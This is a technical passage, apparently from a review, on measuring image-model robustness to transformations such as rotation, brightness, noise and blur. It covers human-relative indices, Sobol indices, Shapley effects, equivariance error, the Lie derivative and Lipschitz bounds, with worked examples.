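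They also measured people. A total of 7,718 online participants saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into 16 categories. This produced about 70,000 answers for images with 14 kinds of corruption and 50,000 for the originals. To compare a model's curve with the human one, the study defines two indices:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which humans lead) / (total area under the human curve)

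MRSI = (area by which the model leads) / (total area under the model's curve)

The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) is 1 if the model is no worse than people at every level of change. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is above 0 if the model is better than people at one or more levels.

Suppose people score 0.9 up to a visible change of 0.8 and 0.3 beyond it, while a model scores 0.8 and 0.5 over the same two ranges. The areas under their curves are 0.78 for people and 0.74 for the model. People lead by 0.1 over the first four fifths of the range, an area of 0.08, so the HMRI is 0.90. The model leads by 0.2 over the last fifth, an area of 0.04, so the MRSI is 0.05. Dividing the model's total area by the total for people would give 0.95, but wouldn't show that people do better on smaller changes and the model does better on larger ones.

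Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 models reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, though the best three beat people when the visible change was above 0.85. The gap between models and people was largest for blur. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an HMRI of 0.57 for glass blur. A little extra training on about 12,000 images blurred the same way raised it to 0.77.

Human performance also varies as a reference. Li, Klein and colleagues found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on their new distortions. They tested 19 students in a dark laboratory and showed them each picture for 2.5 seconds. The models and distortions differ too, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that "human level" depends on who looks, at what and for how long. For heart scans, the comparison would need trained readers, who are much harder to recruit in the thousands.

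Corruptions that change an image by the same visible amount can differ in difficulty, even for people. Shen and colleagues found that human accuracy starts to fall steeply at different values of Δ for different corruptions.

The method doesn't cover rotation, because VIF applies only to changes in pixel values. Shen and colleagues say that geometric changes need a different measure. They mention measures based on neural networks as a possible extension, but warn that the range of changes these can handle may depend unpredictably on their training data. So the most careful of these scales can be used to compare noise with frost, but not to work out how many degrees of rotation match a 10% increase in brightness.

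### How often each setting occurs

Frequencies can put rotation and brightness on one scale without comparing pictures at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. If p(T, θ) is the share of images that arrive with transformation T at setting θ, and D(T, θ) is the drop in score, the expected drop is

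Σ p(T, θ) × D(T, θ),

summed over all transformations and settings. Changing degrees to radians renames the settings but leaves their frequencies alone, so the result stays the same.

Suppose 2% of a hospital's scans are tilted so far that a model's score on them drops by 0.20, and 40% have a different brightness that lowers its score on them by 0.02. Tilt then lowers the average score across all scans by 0.004, and brightness lowers it by 0.008. Brightness lowers the average twice as much, even though the drop on each affected scan is a tenth as large.

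Two transformations can also count as equally strong when they are equally rare in real images. A researcher can find the tilt that only 5% of scans exceed and the brightness change that only 5% exceed, then compare the drops at those two settings. This works for any transformation whose strength can be estimated from real images.

The main obstacle is data, because somebody has to measure the tilt and brightness of many scans, and the results may not apply to another hospital. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that they considered common, but ImageNet-C doesn't use measured frequencies. Apart from scaling by AlexNet's error on each corruption, its score gives snow the same weight as motion blur.

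Weighting by frequency can also hide rare but severe failures. If one file in 10,000 is mirrored and mirroring lowers the model's score by 0.9, the expected drop is 0.00009, even though the outline for that patient is useless.

### A measure designed not to depend on units

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the units mathematically. Their measure applies to a classifier that gives a probability P(y) to every label y. Let p be the probability of the correct label, and let f = −log p, a common measure of error. For a transformation with one setting θ, their influence measure at the neutral setting is

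FI = (df/dθ)² / G, where G = Σ P(y) × (d log P(y) / dθ)².

The numerator measures how fast the error changes, and G, the Fisher information, measures how fast the whole set of probabilities changes. Switching from degrees to radians multiplies both by the same number, so FI stays the same. Shu and Zhu prove that FI also stays the same under any other smooth, reversible change of the settings. Simpler measures based on the gradient alone do change with the units.

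However, a short calculation shows that something else cancels as well. With two classes, the probabilities are p and 1 − p. If p changes at the rate p′, then

(df/dθ)² = p′² / p² and G = p′² / p + p′² / (1 − p) = p′² / ( p(1 − p) ),

so that

FI = (1 − p) / p.

The rate p′ cancels out. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, FI is 0.11 for both rotation and brightness, even if a slight rotation changes the probability a hundred times as fast as a slight brightening. Only a transformation with no effect gets a different value, 0. With more classes, FI also depends on which labels gain and lose probability, but the overall speed still cancels, so FI can't rank transformations by how sensitive the model is to them.

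In their experiments on images, Shu and Zhu changed pixel values directly rather than testing rotation or brightness, and defined FI as the largest value that any small change could produce. With thousands of pixels and ten classes, some change can usually push the probabilities in any direction, so the largest value is again (1 − p) / p. On test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 95% of the values were below 0.68 for ResNet50 and below 0.35 for DenseNet121. These values were calculated for the predicted label, so by the formula the limits correspond to predicted-label probabilities of 0.60 and 0.74. The comparison may mainly show that DenseNet121 was more confident.

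It is probably better to read a larger value as a sign that the model is unsure about the image, though a follow-up, *mFI-PSO* (2020), describes it as a sign that the network is more sensitive to small changes. The measure can still be useful. In Shu and Zhu's tests, most of the images with the largest values were hard even for people to recognise, and the measure was better than the gradient at picking out 3,000 images made by overlapping two digits.

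### Three kinds of noise count three times

Even if every transformation had a fair scale, the average would depend on which ones are included. Three of the 15 types in ImageNet-C are noise and four are blur, so a plain average gives noise 20% of the weight and blur 27%, but brightness only 7%.

The table gives the drops of two imaginary models for five transformations.

| Transformation | Model E | Model F |
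|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Shot noise | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Impulse noise | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Mean of all five | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Mean with noise counted once | 0.117 | 0.100 |

E is less sensitive than F if each row counts equally, but more sensitive if noise counts once. If rotation and brightness share the remaining weight equally, the order of E and F changes when noise has 46% of the total weight.

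Published results can change order in the same way. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured which corruptions in ImageNet-C test nearly the same thing. They trained one network on images with corruption a and another on images with corruption b, then checked how much each kind of training helped with the other corruption. If gain(a, b) is the improvement on b from training on a, the overlap is

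O(a, b) = max( 0, ½ × [ gain(a, b) / gain(b, b) + gain(b, a) / gain(a, a) ] ).

The overlap between two corruptions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if training on one doesn't help with the other. The noises overlapped strongly with each other, and the eight corruptions with the most overlap were the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. Two types of network gave very similar results.

The study then compared networks on these eight corruptions and on the other seven. ANT3x3, trained with specially chosen noise, had a mean corruption error of 60 on the first group and 68 on the second. AugMix, trained on mixtures of altered images, had 66 and 65. Averaged over all 15 types, ANT3x3 has the lower error, at 63.7 compared with 65.5 for AugMix. If the eight overlapping types count as one, AugMix has the lower error, at 65.1 compared with 67.0. The order changes when the group of eight has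 a third of the total weight, and in ImageNet-C it has just over half.

A transformation that is missing from the list has a weight of zero. Laugros and colleagues added two transformations that don't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C, one that paints over the edges of the picture and one that covers a square inside it. ANT3x3 had errors of 58 and 71 on these, compared with 53 and 63 for an ordinary ResNet-50, although it was clearly better than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

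It isn't obvious which transformations belong together. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) warns against including corruptions that overlap much more with the rest of the list than others do, because some kinds of corruption then count too much. But overlap depends on what a network learns from training on one corruption. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way as each other, and so did five kinds of blur. Most of the models, however, did better with very strong uniform noise than with very strong Gaussian noise. By human standards those two are one transformation, but a test with only one of them would miss a real difference between models. The four families of ImageNet-C don't settle the matter either, since they put brightness under weather and contrast under digital effects.

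Ranking the models separately on each transformation and averaging the ranks avoids the problem of units. In an experiment with artificial scores, *What are the best systems?* (2022) found that doubling the scores on one task badly distorted a ranking based on mean scores but did not affect one based on ranks. But ranks don't show how large the differences between models are. In *fev-bench*, a group of statistical methods beat other models more often than the model CatBoost did (45.5% of comparisons against 34.4%), yet CatBoost reduced errors more on average. Adding another model to the comparison can also change the ranks, and if the transformations include three kinds of noise, noise still counts three times in the average.

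*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports the error in the worst scenario separately from the averages. This worst-case error depends on how severe the designers made each fault, but not on how many similar faults they listed.

If one model has a smaller drop than another for every transformation at every setting, it ranks better under any choice of weights. When the results are mixed, a researcher can report the drop for each transformation and the weight at which the ranking changes. For ANT3x3 and AugMix, that weight is one third, so readers who care mostly about noise and blur would choose ANT3x3, and those who expect mainly changes in lighting or weather would choose AugMix.

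## Transformations applied together

Suppose a heart model scores 0.9 on upright, well-lit scans, 0.9 on tilted scans and 0.9 on dark scans, but 0.1 on scans that are both tilted and dark. A researcher who tests tilt and darkness separately will see two flat curves and conclude that the model is robust to both. No weighting of the two results can reveal the failure, because neither test included scans that were both tilted and dark.

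### What statisticians mean by "global"

In statistics, a sensitivity analysis is global if all factors vary at once over their whole range. A factor is anything the researcher varies, such as the angle or the brightness. Ankenbrand and colleagues meant something different by global interpretability, which they hoped to approach by testing many images. Testing rotation alone on a thousand images doesn't show how a model handles hearts that are both rotated and dark.

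*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one factor at a time. If each factor's range is scaled to length 1, the possible combinations of three factors form a cube. A one-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves up to half a unit along one axis at a time, so it can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. All its points lie within the largest sphere that fits in the cube.

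| Factors | Share of the space inside the sphere | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% (π/4) | 0.71 |
| 3 | 52.4% (π/6) | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.58 |

With ten factors, 99.75% of all combinations are further from the centre than any in the test. Some transformations, such as added noise, go in only one direction, so the neutral setting is at a corner instead of the centre. The shares stay the same, because the test then covers one section of a sphere with twice the radius.

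The untested space matters only if the factors interact. If tilt always lowers a model's score by 0.1 and darkness always lowers it by 0.2, both together lower it by 0.3, and separate tests predict every corner exactly. For such models, Saltelli (2016) goes too far in comparing one-at-a-time testing of ten factors to "total blindness" about what the model does. However, the sphere overstates how much one-at-a-time testing covers, because the tests cover only a few lines through it. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore the space of factors properly.

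### Testing combinations directly

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on every combination of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at six levels including zero (6⁴ = 1,296 combinations). They looked for the combinations that most harm the classifier's performance for a given loss of image similarity. A combination qualified if no other did more harm with the same or less loss of similarity, or the same harm with less loss.

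With SSIM as the measure of similarity, 27 combinations qualified, and 18 of them used more than one corruption. With KID, which compares whole sets of images using a trained network, 23 of 27 did. Single corruptions still qualified at a higher rate under SSIM, with 9 of the 20 possible ones qualifying, compared with 18 of the 1,275 mixtures. The result doesn't prove that corruptions interact, because two mild corruptions whose effects simply add up could also do more harm than one strong corruption at the same similarity.

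*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) proposes a more direct check for whether two transformations interact. If they act independently, the model's accuracy under both should be the product of its accuracies under each alone, so 0.9 and 0.8 predict 0.72. A measured accuracy far from 0.72 would suggest an interaction.

However, this rule counts the model's ordinary errors twice. One of the tested models, which detects objects in driving scenes, had an accuracy of 82.2% on unaltered images. Two harmless transformations would leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but the rule predicts 67.6% (82.2% × 82.2%). Dividing the product by the accuracy on unaltered images corrects this.

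Their software can also work without the rule. It runs every test with one or two transformations, then trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) to predict the results for larger combinations. With four transformations at six levels, this takes 171 tests instead of 1,296. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7% on four image tasks and one language task. But in the experiments with three transformations, the error reached 0.109 when all three were at level 3 or higher. A random forest can only average results from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy lower than that of the worst test with one or two transformations. Its predictions for combinations of strong transformations are therefore poor if three transformations together do much more harm than two.

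### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices summarise all the combinations by splitting up the variance of the score. Let Y be the score, and let X₁ to X_k be the settings of k transformations, drawn at random and independently of each other. The first-order index of transformation j is

S_j = V( E(Y | X_j) ) / V(Y).

Here E(Y | X_j) is the mean score at one setting of transformation j, averaged over all settings of the others, and V is the variance. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, explain S_j as the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if one could fix X_j. The total index is

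T_j = E( V(Y | X_~j) ) / V(Y),

where X_~j stands for all the settings except X_j. It is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if one fixed everything else and let only X_j vary.

With independent factors, the variance splits exactly, as it did for a table of images and settings. For three factors,

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ and T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃.

The terms with several numbers are interactions. If a factor has no interactions, its two indices are equal. The total indices can add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts towards every factor in it.

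Suppose the four combinations of darkness and tilt are equally common for the heart model that fails on dark, tilted scans. The mean score is 0.7 and the variance is 0.12. The mean score is 0.9 without tilt and 0.5 with it. These two means have a variance of 0.04, so the first-order index of tilt is one third. Darkness has the same index, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance, so both total indices are two thirds. The one-at-a-time curves were flat, but even the first-order indices reveal the problem because their averages include scans with the other transformation.

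An interaction here means any departure from additive effects. Suppose tilt and darkness each halve a model's accuracy from 1 to 0.5, and together reduce it to 0.25. The two effects are independent in the sense that they multiply, yet about 5% of the variance counts as interaction. Taking the logarithm of the accuracy would remove this interaction, so the size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output.

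### Estimating the indices by sampling

To estimate a total index, the researcher needs pairs of runs that differ in only one setting. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues describe the standard procedure:

1. Draw N random combinations of settings and write them into a table A, with one row per combination and one column per transformation. Make a second table B in the same way.
2. For transformation j, copy A and replace column j with the same column from B.
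3. Run the model on every row of A and of the copy.
4. Square the difference between the two scores in each row, add up the squares and divide by 2N. The result estimates the numerator of T_j.
5. Divide by the variance of all the scores in A.

The formula has a factor of 2 because the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance. In the heart model, half of the pairs differ in tilt, and tilt changes the output only for the half of the scans that are dark. A quarter of the pairs therefore have a squared difference of 0.64, and the rest have 0. The average is 0.16, half of that is 0.08, and dividing by 0.12 gives two thirds, as before.

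The first-order index needs no extra runs. The researcher plots the scores from A against the setting of transformation j, draws a smooth curve through the points, and divides the variance of the curve by the variance of the scores. The curve is again an average, but over the other transformations instead of over images.

The procedure takes N(k + 1) runs per image. With N = 1,000 rows and k = 10 transformations, that is 11,000 runs for one image and 2.2 million for a batch of 200. Listing every interaction is also impractical, because ten transformations have 1,023 terms, 45 of them for pairs. Researchers therefore usually report only the first-order and total index of each transformation.

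### A weld classifier and a car emblem classifier

When each run takes a lot of computation, researchers often replace the model with a surrogate, as *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) explains. A surrogate is an approximation that is fitted to a limited number of runs and takes little computation to evaluate. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compute Sobol indices for a model that inspects welds and another that BMW uses to check the emblems on its cars.

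Their surrogate is a polynomial in the settings. They chose its terms to be uncorrelated over the tested range, so the terms' variances add up. To get the index for brightness alone, they add the variances of all terms that contain only brightness and divide by the total variance. The terms that contain both brightness and tilt, and no other setting, give the interaction of those two in the same way.

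A polynomial can take any value, but a probability p must lie between 0 and 1. The polynomial was therefore fitted to the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), which has no limits. As a result, the indices describe variance in the log-odds rather than in p. A rise in p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 2.2. Small changes in p when the answer is not in doubt can thus contribute as much variance as changes that matter.

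The weld classifier is a ResNet18 network that sorts pictures into good welds and five kinds of defect. Bahr and colleagues took one picture and drew 1,000 combinations of brightness (from 0 to 2 times the original), rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and tilt (up to 20 degrees either way). The polynomial had a relative error of 0.057 and gave these indices:

| Source of variance | Sobol index |
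|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three | 0.061 |

The paper doesn't list total indices, but they follow from the table. The total for tilt is 0.370 + 0.162 + 0.096 + 0.061 = 0.689. The totals for brightness and rotation are 0.424 and 0.297, both more than twice their first-order values. Interactions make up 35% of the variance, which separate tests of the three transformations would have missed.

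The paper's text mistakenly gives 0.03 as the individual influence of both brightness and rotation. In the table, 0.03 is the interaction between the two, and their individual values are 0.171 and 0.110.

Some of the interaction probably comes from the choice of brightness range. At a brightness of 0 the picture is completely black, so rotating or tilting it changes nothing. Rotation and tilt must therefore have less effect near that end of the range than in the middle, whatever the classifier has learned.

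For the emblem classifier, they changed the actual scene instead of editing a picture. They took 100 photographs under an adjustable lamp, with the emblem at any angle and the light between 0 and 7,000 lux. Rotation alone accounted for 0.368 of the variance, brightness alone for 0.229 and their interaction for 0.403. If the factory could fix the angle, the variance would fall by 36.8% on average, and fixing the light would lower it by 22.9%.

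These figures are less reliable than those for the welds. The indices describe the polynomial, and its relative error was 0.23, four times as high as for the weld classifier. A polynomial up to the sixth power in one setting and the fifth in the other can have as many as 42 coefficients, which is many to fit to 100 photographs, so some of the large interaction could come from fitting noise.

Bahr and colleagues used a single fixed image for the weld analysis and left open whether the indices hold across a dataset. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI* (2026) studied a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, and averaged the indices computed for each image. Hue had the highest total index at 0.524, followed by brightness at 0.375, saturation at 0.195, contrast at 0.110 and sharpness at 0.022. Most of each factor's influence came from the factor alone rather than from interactions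 with the others.

Averaging indices across images gives an image whose output hardly changes as much weight as one whose output changes a lot. Suppose one image has an output variance of 0.0004, all from brightness, and another has 0.04, all from tilt. The average index is 0.5 for both transformations, although tilt causes 99% of the two images' combined variance. Adding up the variances across images before dividing gives the correct proportion.

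### Image class and order as factors

The image itself can also be a factor. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, included the image's class and whether it came from the training or validation set. They studied three networks, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, with one set of five transformations and another of seven. They measured the variance of activations, the numbers that a network's units pass to the next layer, rather than a score.

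The order of the transformations was also a factor in the analysis. Blacking out a rectangle and then rotating the picture gives a different result from rotating it first. Five transformations have 120 possible orders, and seven have 5,040. This factor had low first-order indices but high total indices, so it acted mainly through interactions with other factors. Anyone who combines transformations should therefore state the order they used or vary it.

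The first-order index for the image's class grew in deeper layers, as expected in a network that has to output a class. The deepest layers were still sensitive to some simple transformations, and all three networks were strongly sensitive to the removal of colour. Removing colour also lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 69.7% to 55.9%.

A transformation can change a network's activations without affecting its answer. Mirroring the images produced clear patterns of sensitivity in the activations but left ResNet18's accuracy at 69.6%. A mirrored dog is in a different place, so different units respond to it, but the network can still recognise it.

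### Shapley effects for dependent factors

Applying seven transformations at once can make a picture unrecognisable, so Kharyuk and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment with a switch that turned each transformation on or off at random. When the switch for rotation is off, the angle has to be 0, so the angle depends on the switch. This is a problem because, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains, the variance can no longer be split uniquely among factors that are dependent, and a Sobol index is no longer a percentage of the variance.

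They turned to Shapley effects, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define them as follows. Let c(u) = V( E(Y | X_u) ) / V(Y) be the share of the variance that a group u of factors explains. With d factors in all, the Shapley effect of factor i is

Sh_i = Σ [ (d − |u| − 1)! |u|! / d! ] × [ c(u with i) − c(u) ],

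where the sum runs over all groups u without i, including the empty one, and |u| is the number of factors in the group. In other words, the researcher adds the factors one by one, notes how much more of the variance each one explains when it joins, and averages this over all possible orders of joining.

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. When the factors are independent, Shapley effects split each interaction equally among the factors involved, so each factor's effect lies between its first-order and total indices. For the weld classifier, the effects are 0.519 for tilt, 0.287 for brightness and 0.193 for rotation.

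Kharyuk and colleagues may not have needed Shapley effects. Each angle depends on the switch that turns its transformation on or off, but not on the switches or settings of other transformations. They treated each switch and its settings as one factor, so the factors were independent and Sobol indices would still have worked. Instead, they computed Sobol indices with every transformation always on and Shapley effects with the switches, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare. For example, the Shapley effects showed an influence of the training and validation sets that the first- and second-order Sobol indices didn't, and the switches may be part of the reason.

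Correlated transformations in real scans are a better reason to use Shapley effects. A restless patient may produce a scan that is both tilted and blurred. In the extreme case, the amount of tilt and the amount of blur determine each other. If the model reacts only to blur, both first-order indices are 1, because knowing the tilt reveals the blur. Both total indices are 0, because fixing one factor also fixes the other. The Shapley effects are 0.5 each.

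An effect of 0.5 for tilt fairly describes which scans get bad outlines, but it doesn't describe the model, which ignores tilt. Someone studying the model can avoid this problem by setting tilt and blur independently, which is easy with artificial transformations but impossible with scans as they arrive. The drawback is that independent settings include combinations that may never occur in a hospital.

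### Shares of an unknown total

Sobol indices and Shapley effects show where the variance comes from, but not how large it is. The heart model whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on dark, tilted scans has the same indices as one whose score falls only to 0.89. Both have first-order indices of one third and total indices of two thirds, but the standard deviation of the score is 0.35 for the fragile model and 0.004 for the robust one.

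This happens in published work too. *Automated concrete crack detection enhanced by deep learning and generative adversarial networks* (2026) varied six settings of its method, such as the threshold for marking a pixel as a crack. The indices work the same way for these settings as for image transformations. The threshold had the highest total index, 0.38, although performance stayed within 3% across reasonable settings. Kharyuk and colleagues likewise found no connection between the units in their networks that were most sensitive to a single transformation and those with the most variance.

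The shares also depend on the range chosen for each transformation. The model in the earlier example loses 0.005 per degree of rotation and 0.2 per doubling of brightness. Suppose the two don't interact, the angle varies evenly from 0 to 40 degrees, and the brightness varies evenly from no change to one doubling. Each transformation can then cause a loss of up to 0.2, and each has an index of 0.5. If the researcher stops at 20 degrees, the variance from rotation falls to a quarter, because variance grows with the square of the range. The same model then has an index of 0.2 for rotation and 0.8 for brightness.

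*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) notes that, in general, the indices are useful only to the extent that they remain stable when the assumed distributions change. A companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), cites earlier work in which such changes altered the ranking of the factors. A researcher who knows how often each setting occurs in use can sample settings at those frequencies. Otherwise, it is worth computing the indices for several plausible ranges to check whether the same transformation ranks first each time.

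The standard deviation of the score is the most important number to report beside the indices, because it lets a reader convert shares of variance back into amounts. Multiplying a total index by the variance and taking the square root gives the typical spread in the score that a transformation causes when the others are fixed. For tilt, this spread is 0.28 in the fragile heart model and 0.0035 in the robust one.

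Like a drop, the standard deviation doesn't show how good the scores are, so the report should also give the score at the neutral setting and the mean over all combinations. The score for the worst combination found shows whether the model does badly on particular combinations, as with the dark, tilted scans. The report should also include the ranges and distributions of the settings and the error of any surrogate.

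The weld study gives the ranges and the surrogate's error, but its table contains only shares. Its plots show how the predicted probability changes with brightness and rotation while tilt stays at 0. Tilt has by far the largest index, but a reader can't tell whether tilting the picture by 20 degrees makes the classifier wrong or only slightly lowers its confidence.

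## Measures that need no correct answer

An expert who takes 20 minutes per patient needs 100 hours to outline the hearts of 300 people by hand. A researcher who can't get that much expert time can compare a model's outputs with each other instead of with reference masks. These comparisons can prove that the model makes mistakes, but not that it is right.

### Consistency

For a classifier, consistency is the share of images that get the same label before and after a transformation. A common variant compares two transformed copies of each image. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, shifted every test photograph twice at random and measured

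consistency = share of images with F( T(x, θ₁) ) = F( T(x, θ₂) ),

where F is the label that the network ranks first. ResNet-101, a standard network, gave both copies the same label for 90.6% of ImageNet photographs. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) reports 88.1% for a network that had seen no shifted pictures in training.

For segmentation, Zou and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from a picture, ran the model on each, and measured the percentage of pixels in the shared area that got the same label both times. The DeepLab v3+ network scored 95.5% on everyday photographs. Background pixels inflate this percentage, and they also inflate an average of Dice scores over all labels. In the heart image from the misas documentation, the model marked 840 of 65,536 pixels as left ventricle. If it missed the whole ventricle after a transformation, 98.7% of the pixels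 would still keep their label, but the Dice score for the ventricle between the two predictions would be 0.

Computing the overlap separately for each structure is therefore better. Zou and colleagues did something similar for Mask R-CNN, a model that outlines individual objects. They counted an object as consistent only if its two outlines had an IoU above 0.9, and the model scored just 62.9%.

### Outputs that stay and outputs that move

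If someone turns a heart scan by 20 degrees, the label "heart" should stay the same, but the outline of the heart should turn by 20 degrees too. A model whose output stays the same is invariant, and one whose output moves with the image is equivariant:

invariance: f( T(x, θ) ) = f(x)

equivariance: f( T(x, θ) ) = T( f(x), θ )

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output should not change, as Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. The outline of a heart chamber can involve both. It should turn with the scan, but the number of pixels inside it, which doctors use to compute the chamber's volume, should stay the same. The fine-tuned heart model's output was too invariant, because it kept marking the right-hand side of the picture after a half turn.

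The equivariance error measures how far a model is from this ideal:

E(x, θ) = ‖ f( T(x, θ) ) − T( f(x), θ ) ‖².

Here f gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the heart, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. For finished masks, 1 minus the IoU of the two masks measures the difference. *Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* (2026) used this measure on 15 images. For the better of two segmentation methods, the difference was exactly 0 at a rotation of 90 degrees and peaked at 0.256 near 45 degrees. Some of the 0.256 may come from rounding to the pixel grid, which a 90-degree rotation avoids.

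Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) leave out the pixels lost this way, and *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture.

The error depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so dividing them all by 10 divides the error by 100. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) expresses the error as a percentage of the model's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The percentage is easier to interpret, but computing an ordinary loss requires the correct answers.

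### The Lie derivative

Gruver and colleagues measure equivariance for very small transformations. They turn the image by a tiny angle, run the model, turn the output back, and ask how fast the result changes with the angle:

Lf(x) = d/dθ [ T( f( T(x, θ) ), −θ ) ] at θ = 0.

This is the Lie derivative. It is 0 for an equivariant model, because turning the output back always restores the original output. With a classifier there is nothing to turn back. The local equivariance error (LEE) sums this up in one number:

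LEE = average over images of ‖ Lf(x) ‖² / (number of outputs).

Software can work out the derivative from the network's own formulas, so nobody has to choose a step size.

Across 410 image classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller errors for shifts, rotations and shearing. Convolutional networks, whose design is meant to make internal patterns shift along with the picture, did no better than transformers of the same accuracy. Larger models, more data and better training often reduced the error more than a layer designed to reduce it.

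Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the error to aliasing, the distortion of fine detail when a grid is too coarse to represent it. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a layer shortens a row of pixels by keeping the larger value of each pair. The row 001100110011 becomes 010101. If the stripes shift by one position, the row is 011001100110, which becomes 111111, so the stripes disappear.

The error was larger on unfamiliar pictures, including microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina, so a low value on everyday photographs is weak evidence that it will be low on a hospital's scans. Like the slope at the neutral setting, the measure is also weak evidence about large angles, although Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to 10 pixels. They doubt that a model should be equivariant to every transformation, such as a shift by 75% of the picture. Like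 a slope, the LEE for rotation depends on the unit of the angle, so it can't be compared with the LEE for shifts.

Later researchers adapted the measure to other questions, such as whether a network's behaviour depends on the sampling frequency of its input (*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, 2025). In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) found a case in which the LEE fails badly. They rotated sets of points and compared a version of the LEE that divides by the size of the output with their own measure, which is based on centred kernel alignment (CKA). Lower values of both measures should mean more equivariance.

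| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Trained with rotations | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotations | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The LEE ranks the one network that is certainly equivariant last and the untrained one first. The equivariant network scores badly because the calculation used the wrong rule for how its internal features should transform. If features rotate like vectors but the calculation treats them as fixed, they change by their own length per radian, which would give a ratio of 1. The untrained network scores well because its output hardly changes, whatever the input.

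CKA checks whether inputs that produced similar features before the rotation still do so afterwards, so it doesn't require a rule for how the features should move. However, a perfect value doesn't prove equivariance, and CKA largely misses aliasing. With a finished outline, there is no risk of choosing the wrong rule, because the correct rotation of an outline is known, but a model that hardly reacts to its input is still a problem.

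### Gradients and Lipschitz constants

Another group of measures ignores the choice of transformation altogether. The gradient ∇f lists how fast an output changes with each pixel, and its length is the fastest rate at which the output can change for any small change to the picture. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which

| f(x) − f(x′) | ≤ K ‖ x − x′ ‖

holds for every pair of pictures. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as measuring the worst-case sensitivity to small changes in the input. The gradient is never longer than K.

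Rotation is only one of the ways in which a picture can change. If v is the rate at which each pixel changes as the picture turns, then

df/dθ = ∇f · v = ‖∇f‖ × ‖v‖ × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradient and v. The length of the gradient gives no information about the cosine. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 independent directions, and the cosine between the gradient and a random direction is typically about 1/256. Rotation isn't a random direction, so its cosine could be much larger than that, or it could be 0.

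A model's Lipschitz constant can be a misleading measure of its sensitivity to a transformation. Suppose a picture has two pixels, u and v. Model G outputs 10(u + v) and model H outputs u − v. Their Lipschitz constants are 14.1 and 1.41, so G looks ten times as sensitive. But if the pixels are 0.8 and 0.2 and a half turn swaps them, G outputs 10 both before and after, while H goes from 0.6 to −0.6.

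The bound is also too loose to be useful for larger rotations. Suppose a rotation typically changes each of the 65,536 pixels by 0.1. The distance between the two images is then about 25.6, so with K = 1 the bound allows a probability to change by that much, though it can't change by more than 1. The bound is valuable when K times the distance is small, because it covers every change of that size, including a deliberate attack.

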